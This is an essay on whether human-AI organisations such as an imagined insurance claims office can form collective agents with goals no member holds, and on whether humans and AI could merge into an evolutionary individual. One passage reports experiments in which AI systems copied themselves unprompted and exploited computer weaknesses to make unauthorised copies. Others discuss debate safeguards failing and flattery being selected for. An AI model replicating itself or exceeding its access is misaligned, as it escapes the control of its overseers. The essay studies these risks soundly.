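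## Whether a joint system would have goals of its own

A company can be an agent without being conscious. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of how organised groups can be agents in their own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares such groups with AI systems. If the account also fits offices where people and machines work together, an office might pursue a goal that nobody in it wants.

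### What makes a group an agent

List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For instance, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company might keep its beliefs in its accounts and its goals in a business plan, and act through its staff.

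The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't meet these conditions as a group. List also excludes workers on strike, because the individual workers remain the agents even when they share an aim and coordinate. But a group can be an agent even when its members disagree. A company whose directors are fighting over its strategy can still qualify if we have to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

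Talk of what a company wants could still be shorthand for what its managers want. List argues that it is more than that:

1. We cannot explain how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents. Economists model firms this way, and political scientists often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union this way during the Cold War.
2. If we cannot explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. We believe in gravity on similar grounds.
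3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups really are agents.

The first premise is the easier one to doubt. Treating a firm as a profit maximiser often gives good predictions, but List requires the treatment to be indispensable. Someone with enough time might predict the firm's behaviour just as well from its managers' goals, its rules and its contracts. Dennett's intentional stance requires only useful predictions, which List accepts only as good evidence that a group meets the three conditions.

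Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The invented claims office probably lacks a voice of its own, since the insurer speaks for it, so the insurer is a more obvious candidate for a group agent.

### Three adjusters and a burst pipe

List and Pettit treat groups as more than the sum of their members mainly because of a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the insurer gives a doubtful burst-pipe claim to three of its adjusters. It should pay if the policy covers this kind of leak and the damage is genuine, and otherwise refuse.

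| | Does the policy cover it? | Is the damage genuine? | Should the office pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adjuster's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes two ways to avoid this. Under the premise-based procedure, the office votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from the results. It then pays, although two of the three adjusters think it shouldn't. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the office votes only on payment and refuses. But it then can't tell the customer which condition the claim failed, because for each condition, most of the adjusters think the claim met it.

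Pettit gives a more extreme version. Suppose the customer must also have reported the leak in time, and each adjuster doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so an office that bases its decision on those votes pays a claim that all three adjusters would refuse.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that better voting rules can't remove the problem altogether. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes the four conditions that no procedure can meet together when the questions are logically connected in this way:

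- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of individual judgments, provided that each member's judgments are consistent and complete.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete too.
- Anonymity: every member's judgments have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each question depends only on the members' judgments on that question, and in the same way for every question.

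The office has to give up at least one of these conditions. It could require a majority of more than two thirds, which guarantees consistency when there are three questions. With three adjusters that means unanimity, so in the burst-pipe case the office would have no view on anything. It could give a senior adjuster's opinion more weight, but it would lose some of what the others know. The majority would also be consistent if the adjusters' opinions lined up along a single spectrum, but the office can't rely on that. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, as the premise-based procedure does by ignoring what the adjusters think about payment itself.

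The dilemma shows that a group's judgments need not be a simple sum of its members' judgments. Two offices could employ adjusters with identical opinions on every question, yet one would pay and the other refuse because they follow different procedures. To predict an office's decision, we need to know both its adjusters' opinions and its procedure, but nothing else, because together they determine the result.

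The office's payment doesn't show that the office has a desire distinct from those of its adjusters. All three adjusters want to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones, and the payment serves that goal. A spreadsheet that counted the votes and applied the rule would also pay the claim, but few people would say that it wanted to pay.

The same arithmetic can produce an aim that most members reject. Suppose one majority wants the office to be the cheapest in the country, another wants it to be the fastest, and everyone agrees that it can be both only by automating. Most members may still oppose automation, as Ben and Carla opposed payment. If the office reasoned from its premises, it would adopt automation as an aim anyway. That aim would become a goal, and not just a line in the minutes, if the office kept finding new ways to automate after its first attempt failed.

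### Does every goal begin in a member?

Individualists think that groups have no goals beyond those of the people in them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a long dispute about this. In 1979 Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the corporation itself. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later added that only individual people, who have conscious minds, literally have intentions, and that a corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense.

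The dispute about consciousness is partly about words. Someone who agrees with Velasquez can read every claim about a group's goals as a claim that the group acts as if it had those goals. This hardly changes the practical question, because an office that acts as if it had a goal of saving money could still underpay its customers.

The point about origins is more interesting, but a goal can come from one agent and belong to another. Ana may have learned to value fairness from her mother, but the value is still Ana's. List similarly distinguishes contributing to a group's action from being the agent who performs it. Members may contribute unwittingly, or only as parts of the group's structure. In his view, they share responsibility for what the group does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation.

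Individualists can therefore reasonably ask for an example in which we know what every member of a group wants and the group still has a goal that none of them has. The burst-pipe case is not such an example.

Moen's objection is harder to answer, because he accepts prediction as the test of agency and argues that groups often fail it. Suppose Ben cares much more about refusing the claim than about how the office answers the other questions. If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the office pays the claim. So Ben votes that the policy doesn't cover the leak, although he thinks it does. Coverage now loses by two votes to one, and the office refuses the claim. It also records that its policy excludes such leaks, although two of its three adjusters believe the policy covers them. We need to know what Ben wants to explain this judgment, because it makes no sense if we treat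 the office as a rational agent that forms beliefs from the evidence.

List and Pettit have suggested ways to make members prefer honest voting, but Moen doubts these would work. How much dishonest voting matters depends on the group. Members of a court or a hiring committee often care about the result, while a salaried adjuster has little to gain from refusing a stranger's claim. Members also have to understand the procedure well enough to exploit it. Ben can see what his vote does in a group of three, but in the full office of forty, monthly retraining mixes his signed figures with everyone else's, so he would find it much harder to steer the result. Moen's argument is strongest for small committees and weaker for large systems that none of their members understand.

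### When some of the members are machines

List thinks that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware. Agency can run on biological hardware, as in animals, electronic hardware, as in robots, or social hardware, as in companies. Kendy Hess seems to have had a similar comparison in mind in her July 2025 keynote, "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology", at a workshop in the *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) programme of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

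List also points out that people make up a group agent, so it can't act unless some of them do, whereas an AI system's designers only bring it into existence, as parents do a child, and it may then run with little or no human input. It seems to follow that a company could replace its staff with programs one at a time and keep the same goals throughout. Its employees would then be leaving the larger agent rather than being absorbed into it, even if they had no say.

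Groups that contain both people and AI agents fall between those two extremes. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, expects companies like Boeing to employ AI engineers, managers and inspectors alongside human ones. He argues that the people in such a company might not form a group agent by themselves, with the AI agents as its tools. A company's left-handed employees don't usually form an agent, because they have no goals or actions apart from those of the whole company, and they still wouldn't if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. The mixed group might therefore be the only group agent in the company.

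Storrs-Fox is mainly concerned with blame. He argues that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply some understanding of morality to that action, and that present AI systems probably have no such understanding. A mixed group can get this understanding from its human members, but only if they play a suitable role in bringing about the action. So an office whose adjusters signed every claim without reading the AI system's figures might have goals and cause harm, and still not be culpable.

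*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and machines can form a collective agent if their goals align, they contribute different abilities, and their interaction is stable. It considers the objection that these criteria can't distinguish real integration from tool use, and replies that some contributions form part of a system's thinking while others are only instruments for it. The paper also claims that human-AI systems fit neither of two extremes. In a group of stock-trading programs that share data, each program may be an agent but the group is not. In a human body, the person is the agent and the cells are not. People in a human-AI system would then be agents inside a larger agent.

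Aligned goals are a strange criterion for identifying a goal that belongs only to the group. If an insurance adjuster and an AI system both have the goal of accurate payouts, attributing that goal to the pair as well adds nothing. A division of labour isn't evidence of a separate goal either. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents divide up work, coordinate and follow routines, and it attributes this behaviour to shared context, protocols and memory rather than to anything like human motivation.

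### A test for collective agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test for whether a group is a collective agent. The test starts with a detailed causal model of the group, which includes what each member is trying to achieve and how each would react to changes. The next step is to find a simpler model in which a single agent with a single goal replaces several members, along with a translation that matches outcomes and interventions in one model with those in the other. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model gives the same predictions as the detailed one, both without intervention and after every intervention the translation covers.

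The interventions matter because many wrong models fit a system's past behavior. For instance, a thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room warm, until someone rewires the heater to cool the room and the thermostat still turns it on when the room gets cold.

This test requires less than List's argument does. The simple model has to predict correctly, but it doesn't have to be indispensable, because the detailed model is still available and predicts at least as much. An individualist could therefore accept every result and still call the collective agent a convenient summary. But the individualist could no longer assume that the goal in the summary always belongs to one of the members.

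#### Two parts that don't want the reward

The main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train programs by reward. One part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part is maximising the true reward. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, whether the reward is high or low, and the actor's only goal is a high prediction, even if it is wrong.

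Suppose such a program chooses between two subject lines for a shop's marketing email, and its reward is a sale. 20% of customers open the email with subject line A, and 70% open it with B. Of those who open it, 30% buy something, compared with 10% of those who don't. The critic learns to predict a sale from 14% of customers with A (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) and from 24% with B, so the actor chooses B.

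Now the shop changes the text of the email in a way that puts people off. Only 5% of those who open it buy anything, while 10% of the other customers still do. The critic's predictions become 9% for A and 6.5% for B, so the actor switches to A, the subject line that fewer people open. Someone who assumed only that the program wanted sales would have predicted both choices without knowing anything about actors and critics.

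Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for every combination of such probabilities when there is one decision and the critic predicts as well as possible. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested viewing the pair as a single agent, but hadn't explained why this was legitimate. The result also solves a puzzle. A standard analysis of the separate parts implies that neither has an incentive to affect whether customers open the email, but the pair does, because opening it changes how likely they are to buy.

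The actor-critic pair gives the individualist the example they wanted, a goal that no member has. The goal came from the person who decided to reward sales, but she isn't part of the pair. If she changes her mind but forgets to change the reward, the pair will keep pursuing sales.

The translation covers changes to the customers, the sales and the chosen action, but not tampering with the critic. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions before the shop changed its email, the actor would keep choosing B while sales fell. The pair behaves as one agent only while the critic keeps learning and the actor uses its predictions.

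#### A shared goal is not enough

Two agents can also want the same thing without being one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two departments choosing software. Each department gets 1 point if both use the old program, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they choose differently, because then they can't share files. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new program. But if both departments have the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep it indefinitely.

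The two departments would count as one agent if each chose expecting the other to adapt. Collective agency can depend on how members reason about one another as well as on what they want. This is a problem for the view that aligned goals and steady interaction prove collective agency, because the two departments have both.

### When a goal explains nothing

Anything can be described as a rational agent if we assume it values every possible outcome equally. Under that assumption, a rock is always perfectly rational, because no other behaviour would have led to an outcome it valued more. The description is compatible with anything the rock might do, so it predicts nothing. Any group could be described as a collective agent in the same way.

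Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its response to the same observations differs between at least two contexts. The rock fails this test, and so does the thermostat, because it follows one rule whether the heater warms the room or cools it.

This definition excludes fixed rules but not constant goals. A thermostat whose rule changed at random whenever the power supply fluctuated would technically meet it, even if the thermostat's goal gave every outcome the same value. An analyst who wants to learn anything therefore also has to name a goal that rules out some behaviour.

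The definition lets Jørgensen and colleagues prove a limit on when agency can appear at a higher level. They assume that the simple model is a "strong" abstraction, which means that any setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. A mechanism here is whatever determines how a variable gets its value, such as a person's strategy. A decision-maker in the simple model is then not a non-trivial agent if two conditions both hold:

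- The translation never merges different values of the things that directly influence the decision. Mathematicians call such a translation injective.
- All the detailed mechanisms behind the decision are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If forty adjusters each follow a rulebook that never changes, whatever their payouts lead to, the second condition holds. If the simple model also keeps all the information they act on, the office can't be a non-trivial agent, however large it is and however much data passes through it.

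The first condition is there because a crude description can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose every adjuster always pays small storm claims and refuses large ones, and the share of storm claims that are small falls from 80% one year to 40% the next. A model that recorded only "storm claim" would show the office paying 80% of storm claims and then 40%, so the office would seem to have become stricter even though no rule had changed.

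The proposition holds in only one direction, so if the adjusters do change their strategies, the office might be an agent, or forty people might have changed their minds separately. Jørgensen and colleagues call the result a first example and want a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge. They suggest that such results could help to check AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other so that people can judge which is right. Having the systems argue might fail as a safeguard if the two sides had in effect become one agent with some other goal.

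### A thousand voters and five countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the one-agent description fits under different voting rules. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her own country's pollution and *Q* is the total from all five. She gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the total. *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person.

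Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how all the votes would settle. The simple model replaced the 1,000 citizens with five countries, each an agent with a goal of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' goals. They tested it on 500 new examples against a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the preferences changed.

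| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picks the level with the highest total satisfaction, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average differences from the true pollution levels, added up over the five countries.

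The first result is mostly a check on the method. A country that maximises its citizens' total satisfaction is an agent with that goal by construction, so the network only had to find it. The median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that it would make a country behave like an agent with a goal of this form, but it nearly did. Under the random dictator, a country gets a new goal with every draw, and treating it as one agent gave worse predictions than assuming that nothing changed. This doesn't rule out dictatorships as agents, since a country with one permanent dictator would be very easy to predict, though only because its goals would be the dictator's.

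None of these countries has a goal foreign to its citizens, and in the first case the country's goal is the sum of theirs. It is therefore one question whether a group is a collective agent and another whether its goal differs from its members' goals. The actor-critic pair is the more useful example for the second question.

### Testing the claims office for a goal nobody has

Jørgensen and colleagues studied formal games and simulated votes, not real organisations of people and AI. They also assumed everyone responds optimally to everyone else, which real adjusters don't do. Still, their test suggests what to look for in the claims office.

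The office as described so far has no goal of cutting costs, because the monthly retraining does not depend on what a claim finally costs the insurer.

A small change could give it such a goal. Suppose the managers want careful work and believe that careless settlements cost more in the end. After a year, they score every claim, giving higher scores to those that turned out cheap for their type. The AI system predicts the score for each possible payout, and the adjusters, whose bonuses depend on the score, choose the payout with the best prediction. The AI system thus serves as the critic and the adjusters as the actor. Nobody is trying to cut costs, since the adjusters want high scores and the managers want careful work, but the joint system could have that goal.

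To find out whether the office is, the insurer could change which payout is cheaper. Suppose the office can pay either £1,000 or £800 for a damaged floor worth £1,000. At first, 10% of customers who get £800 appeal, and each appeal costs the insurer another £500, so the lower payout costs £850 on average. The insurer then makes appeals much easier in one region, without telling the adjusters or changing their rules, and 60% of underpaid customers there appeal. The lower payout now costs £1,100 on average in that region, more than paying in full.

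| What explains the payouts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The adjusters aim for fair value | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| The office has a fixed habit of paying too little | £800 | £800 |
| The office pursues lower costs | £800 | £1,000 |

Only the third explanation predicts a switch, which should come once the AI system has learned the new scores. If the office became more generous at that point, that would be evidence that it is trying to save money.

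One switch could be a coincidence, so the insurer should also reverse the change and see whether payouts fall again. It could then block the office's usual method by forbidding low payouts everywhere. If adjusters started asking for more documents because the system predicted better scores for claims handled that way, and more customers gave up, the office would have reached the same result another way. This would not be evidence that the office had a goal of its own if a manager had ordered the extra paperwork to save money.

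An individualist could fairly say that this goal began with the managers, who designed the score. But the managers wanted careful work, and the office would be pursuing something else. They could also change the office's goal in an afternoon by basing the score on how many customers renew their policies. The adjusters might hardly notice, since they would still choose the payout with the best predicted score.

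## How parts lose independence in evolution, and whether people could

An adjuster who dislikes the claims office can resign, but her liver cells can't leave her body. Their distant ancestors lived alone and divided whenever they had enough food, but a liver cell's genes now reach the next generation only if she has children.

In what biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Because these wholes differ from one another, have offspring and pass on their traits, natural selection acts on each whole as a unit, and biologists call it an evolutionary individual. This is how genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which a queen lays the eggs. According to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that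 human society is going through a similar transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) calls the questions this raises controversial.

The parts of an evolutionary individual never entirely stop evolving independently. A cell with a mutation that keeps it dividing despite the body's signals to stop will leave more descendants than its neighbours for a while, and the result is cancer. Bodies therefore need ways to control their cells.

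### Relatives and strangers

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, which unite relatives, from "egalitarian" ones, which unite unlike partners. The cells of a body are relatives because they all descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes. A liver cell loses little by not reproducing, because the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes. The difficult step for relatives is reproducing as a group.

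Partners of different kinds can each already reproduce. The difficult part is reproducing together in a way that reliably keeps their offspring together. The ancestors of the complex cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi, overcame this difficulty between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago. A bacterium formed an association with a microbe called an archaeon and ended up living inside it. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which release energy from food.

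"Egalitarian" describes how the host cell and the bacterium started, but they did not stay equal. A free-living bacterium typically has a few thousand genes, while a human mitochondrion has 37, only 13 of which code for proteins. The mitochondrion needs more than 1,000 kinds of protein to work, and genes in the cell's nucleus now code for nearly all of them.

Some of the bacterium's genes probably just decayed, because it no longer had to find food or defend itself. Others moved to the nucleus, roughly as follows:

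1. A mitochondrion breaks up and a piece of its DNA gets into the nucleus. The cell usually survives, since it has many other mitochondria.
2. Occasionally the cell starts to use the new copy of a gene and sends the resulting protein back to the mitochondria.
3. The mitochondria's own copies of the gene are now spare. A mutation that ruins them does no harm, so selection no longer removes it.
4. Once those copies have gone, the mitochondria can't make the protein themselves, and can't live without the cell that does.

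Genes rarely moved the other way, because a cell has only one nucleus and dies if that nucleus breaks up. The archaeon's descendants never had to overpower the bacterium's. Each loss could be harmless when it happened but practically impossible to reverse.

### How circumstances can create a unit

Selection can improve the way a group reproduces only if groups already reproduce, which makes it hard to explain how such wholes get started. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can make groups reproduce at first. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

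He imagines a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat. Mats eventually get too heavy and sink, and a cell drifting over from another mat starts a new one on the empty reed. The mats have offspring that resemble them, although the cells have not evolved any ability to form groups. Cells that make short-lived mats die out with them, so selection starts to favour cells that are good for the mat.

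Rainey also reports an experiment on unlike partners. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of a bacterium, identical except that one glows red and the other green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones, with about 100 cells in each. When they chose wells at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. Even one extra doubling per round would put green ahead by 256 to 1 after eight rounds, and a sample of 100 cells would then probably contain no red ones. When they chose the yellowest wells instead, both strains survived.

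A rule imposed from outside made each well a unit of selection, whether or not its bacteria cooperated. Rainey expects that under such a rule, strains would eventually evolve ways of keeping the mixture even, and would then no longer need the rule. A mathematical model supports this prediction, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

Laws and customs could be the scaffold for people. Rainey doubts that they could turn human groups into anything like beehives, because societies don't leave offspring that resemble them. He compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and split the successful groups in two. But each person would have a strong incentive to cheat, and the government would have to enforce the rules forever. Rainey thinks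 a union between people and AI would be much easier to bring about.

### Three routes to a joint individual

In 2023 Rainey called such a union "imminently realizable". Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is more cautious, and the Max Planck Society stresses that the paper explains how to recognise a transition but does not predict one. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within the lineage it joins, as AI comes from people. The paper describes three routes to such a transition.

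| | AI that lasts but has no offspring | AI lineages | AI that children inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | People, including how well they fit in with the AI | AI systems, and later their partnerships with people | Pairs of one person and one AI system |
| What offspring inherit | Their parents' genes and upbringing | The parent system's code and learned settings | Their parents' genes and a copy of a parent's AI |
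| What selection acts on | People, in conditions the AI has shaped | AI systems, and the partnerships if they hold together | The pairs |
| What is missing today | Offspring of the combination | Reproduction that people don't control, and lasting ties between AI lineages and human ones | A reliable rule for passing the AI on |

#### AI as lasting infrastructure

Rainey and Michael Hochberg focused on lasting infrastructure in a 2025 article. Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reproduces the opening, in which they imagine a worldwide AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The system would have no offspring, but it would keep what it learned when its makers retrained it, and it would affect human evolution by changing who has children. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation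 and Convergence* (2025) gives early signs of this, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education.

If people who follow a dating app's suggestions had more children than people who ignore them, selection would favour inherited traits that incline people to follow them. Dairy farming similarly favoured adults who could digest milk, but it didn't make farmers and their cows one organism. In the 2026 paper, Rainey therefore places this route largely outside true evolutionary individuality. It would come closer if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

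#### AI that reproduces

On the second route, AI systems would copy themselves with variations and compete, and some lineages would form partnerships with people. In a paper excerpted by The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry describe two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI could evolve faster than living things because it could pass on what it learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on useful mutations.

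AI systems already have some ability to reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They add that this ability is not yet a result of evolution.

Even if AI could reproduce, its success would still need to be tied to that of particular people. Mitochondria pass from mother to child, so a mitochondrion that harms its host also harms its own chances of being passed on. A flu virus can spread to strangers, so it can do well even if its first host doesn't. A program that can copy itself onto any server is more like the virus. Rainey accepts that AI lineages might evolve interests that conflict with ours, and that a partnership would need some way to police, punish or choose partners.

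#### AI that children inherit

Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. Suppose the law required everyone to have an AI device, and required parents to copy its contents onto a device for each child. Families would then differ in their devices as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations led to more children, selection would act on genes and devices together. Children could inherit the AI without it becoming part of anyone's eggs or sperm, and Rainey notes that parents already pass on phones along with their apps and data.

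Passing assistants down through only one parent would probably work best. If both parents passed on mitochondria, different kinds would compete inside the child, and harmful ones could spread. Two inherited assistants might similarly compete for influence over one child, though their makers could presumably merge them.

Hammers also pass from parents to children and improve over time, but Rainey argues that AI differs because it learns from a particular person and responds at once. Language is a harder comparison because it does both and people depend on it completely. Yet the 2026 paper lists language among the inventions that changed human evolution without creating a new individual. The best explanation is probably that children also learn words from friends, teachers and strangers, so ways of speaking spread between families.

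This is even more true of today's AI assistants. A child might inherit her mother's saved notes, but the model that reads them belongs to a company, which can replace it for every family on the same day. Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes in our bodies, which would evolve with us as a unit only if they passed from mother to baby and no others arrived later. A monthly model update is comparable to a large influx of new microbes. For this route to work, families would need AI that learned from them and stayed different from everyone else's.

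### Companies that leave descendants

The 2026 paper also suggests that AI could let companies reproduce. Companies already vary and compete, but in Rainey's view they don't ordinarily have offspring in the evolutionary sense. For example, a fast-food chain opens many branches from the same manual, but each new branch copies head office rather than an existing branch. If one branch finds a better way to organise its kitchen, the next branch gets that method only if head office adopts it.

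If an AI system had learned a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit and train new people. The new organisation would resemble the particular company the system came from. Rainey offers this as a possibility and names no company that already does it.

The claims office shows how this might work. One adjuster there, who always approved 10% more for water-damaged floors, raised everyone's recommended figure by about 3% in a year. If the insurer opens a second office with a copy of that AI system and forty new adjusters, the second office will inherit the habit the first one acquired, and its adjusters will start out about 3% more generous without having met him.

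Suppose the insurer has ten such offices, each retraining its own copy of the system. In one office, the system has learned to recommend asking customers for more documents. Some customers give up, so that office has the lowest costs in the company. Every year the insurer closes one of the more expensive offices and opens a new one with a copy of the cheapest office's system. After nine years, all ten offices ask for the extra documents, although no manager ever ordered them to.

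Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Suppose 20 of the 40 adjusters in an office often overrule the system, which lowers their bonuses, and half of those who overrule it resign each year. If half of their replacements also overrule it, and nobody else leaves, the number of adjusters who overrule the system falls by a quarter each year. After five years only about five remain, so the office complies much more even though no adjuster has changed her mind.

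An adjuster who can't act on her own judgement has lost some independence, but this isn't a full transition in individuality, because adjusters still have children when they like and with whom they like, and the children needn't work in insurance. The offices have descendants, but each new office recruits its own staff, much as each generation of birds finds its own twigs for a nest. People could therefore be partly absorbed into an organisation that evolves, without their having children becoming part of how the organisation reproduces.

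### Would people be the mitochondria?

In the complex cell, the archaeon's side became the nucleus and the bacterium came to supply energy. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate in a union with AI, and that having created AI would not protect them. Once selection acts on the whole, it favours whatever arrangement leaves the most descendants, regardless of which part came first.

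This last point seems right, and Rainey has a good example of a lineage that came to harm the kind of animal it arose from. Thousands of years ago, a tumour in a dog produced cells that could spread to other dogs, mainly through mating. They have been evolving as a parasite ever since. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have contagious cancers too. Those cells arose from their hosts' own bodies, but that didn't protect the hosts.

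But the argument removes only one kind of protection. People might still be safe because, for instance, they can see a transition coming and pass laws against it, unlike the bacterium. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says the outcome depends less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. Foresight helps less if each step looks harmless at the time, like the bacterium's loss of a spare gene.

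The comparison with mitochondria is also inexact. Rainey and Hochberg imagine AI as the centre for information, while people supply energy and reproduce. Mitochondria supply energy, but the nucleus largely controls their reproduction. In this arrangement, people would in one respect be more like a queen bee, who lays the colony's eggs but doesn't run it. Her workers may raise a replacement if she starts to fail. So keeping control of reproduction might not be enough to keep people in charge.

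Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the wholes, but a stable whole can be bad for a part that has wishes of its own. Mitochondria have been very successful in evolutionary terms, with copies in nearly every animal and plant cell, but most people want more from life than many descendants. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg themselves want people to steer the process to preserve human agency.

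A working group on "symbiogenesis", the merging of organisms into new forms of life, took a more hopeful view when it met at the institute on 17 and 18 September 2026. James Evans of the University of Chicago organised it with Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google. Evans told the Santa Fe Institute that the organisers wanted to guide technology towards "human prosperity, safety, and flourishing". He considers symbiogenesis a promising alternative to stories in which AI either dominates people or serves them. The group plans a position paper and is seeking funding for research on new combinations of human and machine intelligence.

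Google, which paid for part of the meeting, stands to benefit if people think of AI as a future part of themselves. This doesn't make the idea wrong, and biologists and philosophers with no stated connection to Google may well find it useful. A more basic weakness of the institute's article is that it groups the origin of the complex cell with that of multicellular bodies as examples of organisms combining. Those bodies formed from related cells, whose shared genes kept conflict low. People and AI are not related, so the relevant precedent is the complex cell, in which one partner lost nearly all its genes. Merging may still go well for people, but past mergers give little reason to expect it.

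### Slow generations

If people have to evolve to lose their independence, it will take a very long time. Suppose 1% of mothers have an inherited assistant whose advice gives them 10% more surviving daughters than other mothers, and every daughter gets a copy. At 27 years a generation, half of all mothers would have one after about 1,300 years. By then, the company that makes the AI models will have replaced them many times, or may no longer exist.

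Genetic change can be slower still. *Pan-Evo* considers whether people who leave more tasks to AI might evolve smaller brains, which need less energy and make birth safer. It notes that the variants involved are usually rare and recessive, so they have an effect only in people with two copies, and selection might need thousands of generations to change their frequency much. If such a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, only one person in 10,000 has two. Even if those people had 10% more surviving children, the variant would take about 500 generations, or nearly 14,000 years, to reach 2%. According to Neuroscience News, Rob Brooks concludes in a review that AI's effect on human genes will probably be small compared with its effects on people's lives and culture.

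This is a strong objection to the first and third routes. It is weaker against the fastest routes, in which people themselves hardly evolve. AI lineages could produce a new generation in hours, and the claims offices produce one whenever the insurer leases another office.

### Breeding is not natural selection

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that today's AI is domesticated, because developers decide which systems to keep, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate. A gene for a deceptive wing pattern spreads because the deception helps the moth survive, but whether a chatbot is copied doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving its user. Boudry thinks that selfish drives might appear after millions of rounds of selection in the wild, but that intelligence alone is no reason to expect them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he applies the same reasoning to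 AI that developers improve by repeated variation and selection, because people still set the benchmarks.

Boudry probably separates the two processes too sharply. If a company keeps the chatbot version that users like best, and users like flattery, then flattery helps a version leave successors, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it to. In the same way, the ten claims offices came to demand extra documents under managers who were looking only at costs.

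Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong because breeders judge complex AI by how it behaves and can't test for every rare failure. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what went on inside the dog. This is true, but a company can install a badly bred AI system in millions of places within a day, so it could harm far more people than the few a badly bred dog can.

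Both sides agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Boudry and Simon Friederich accept this in *The Selfish Machine*, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close such a danger is.

### A unit of selection may have no goals

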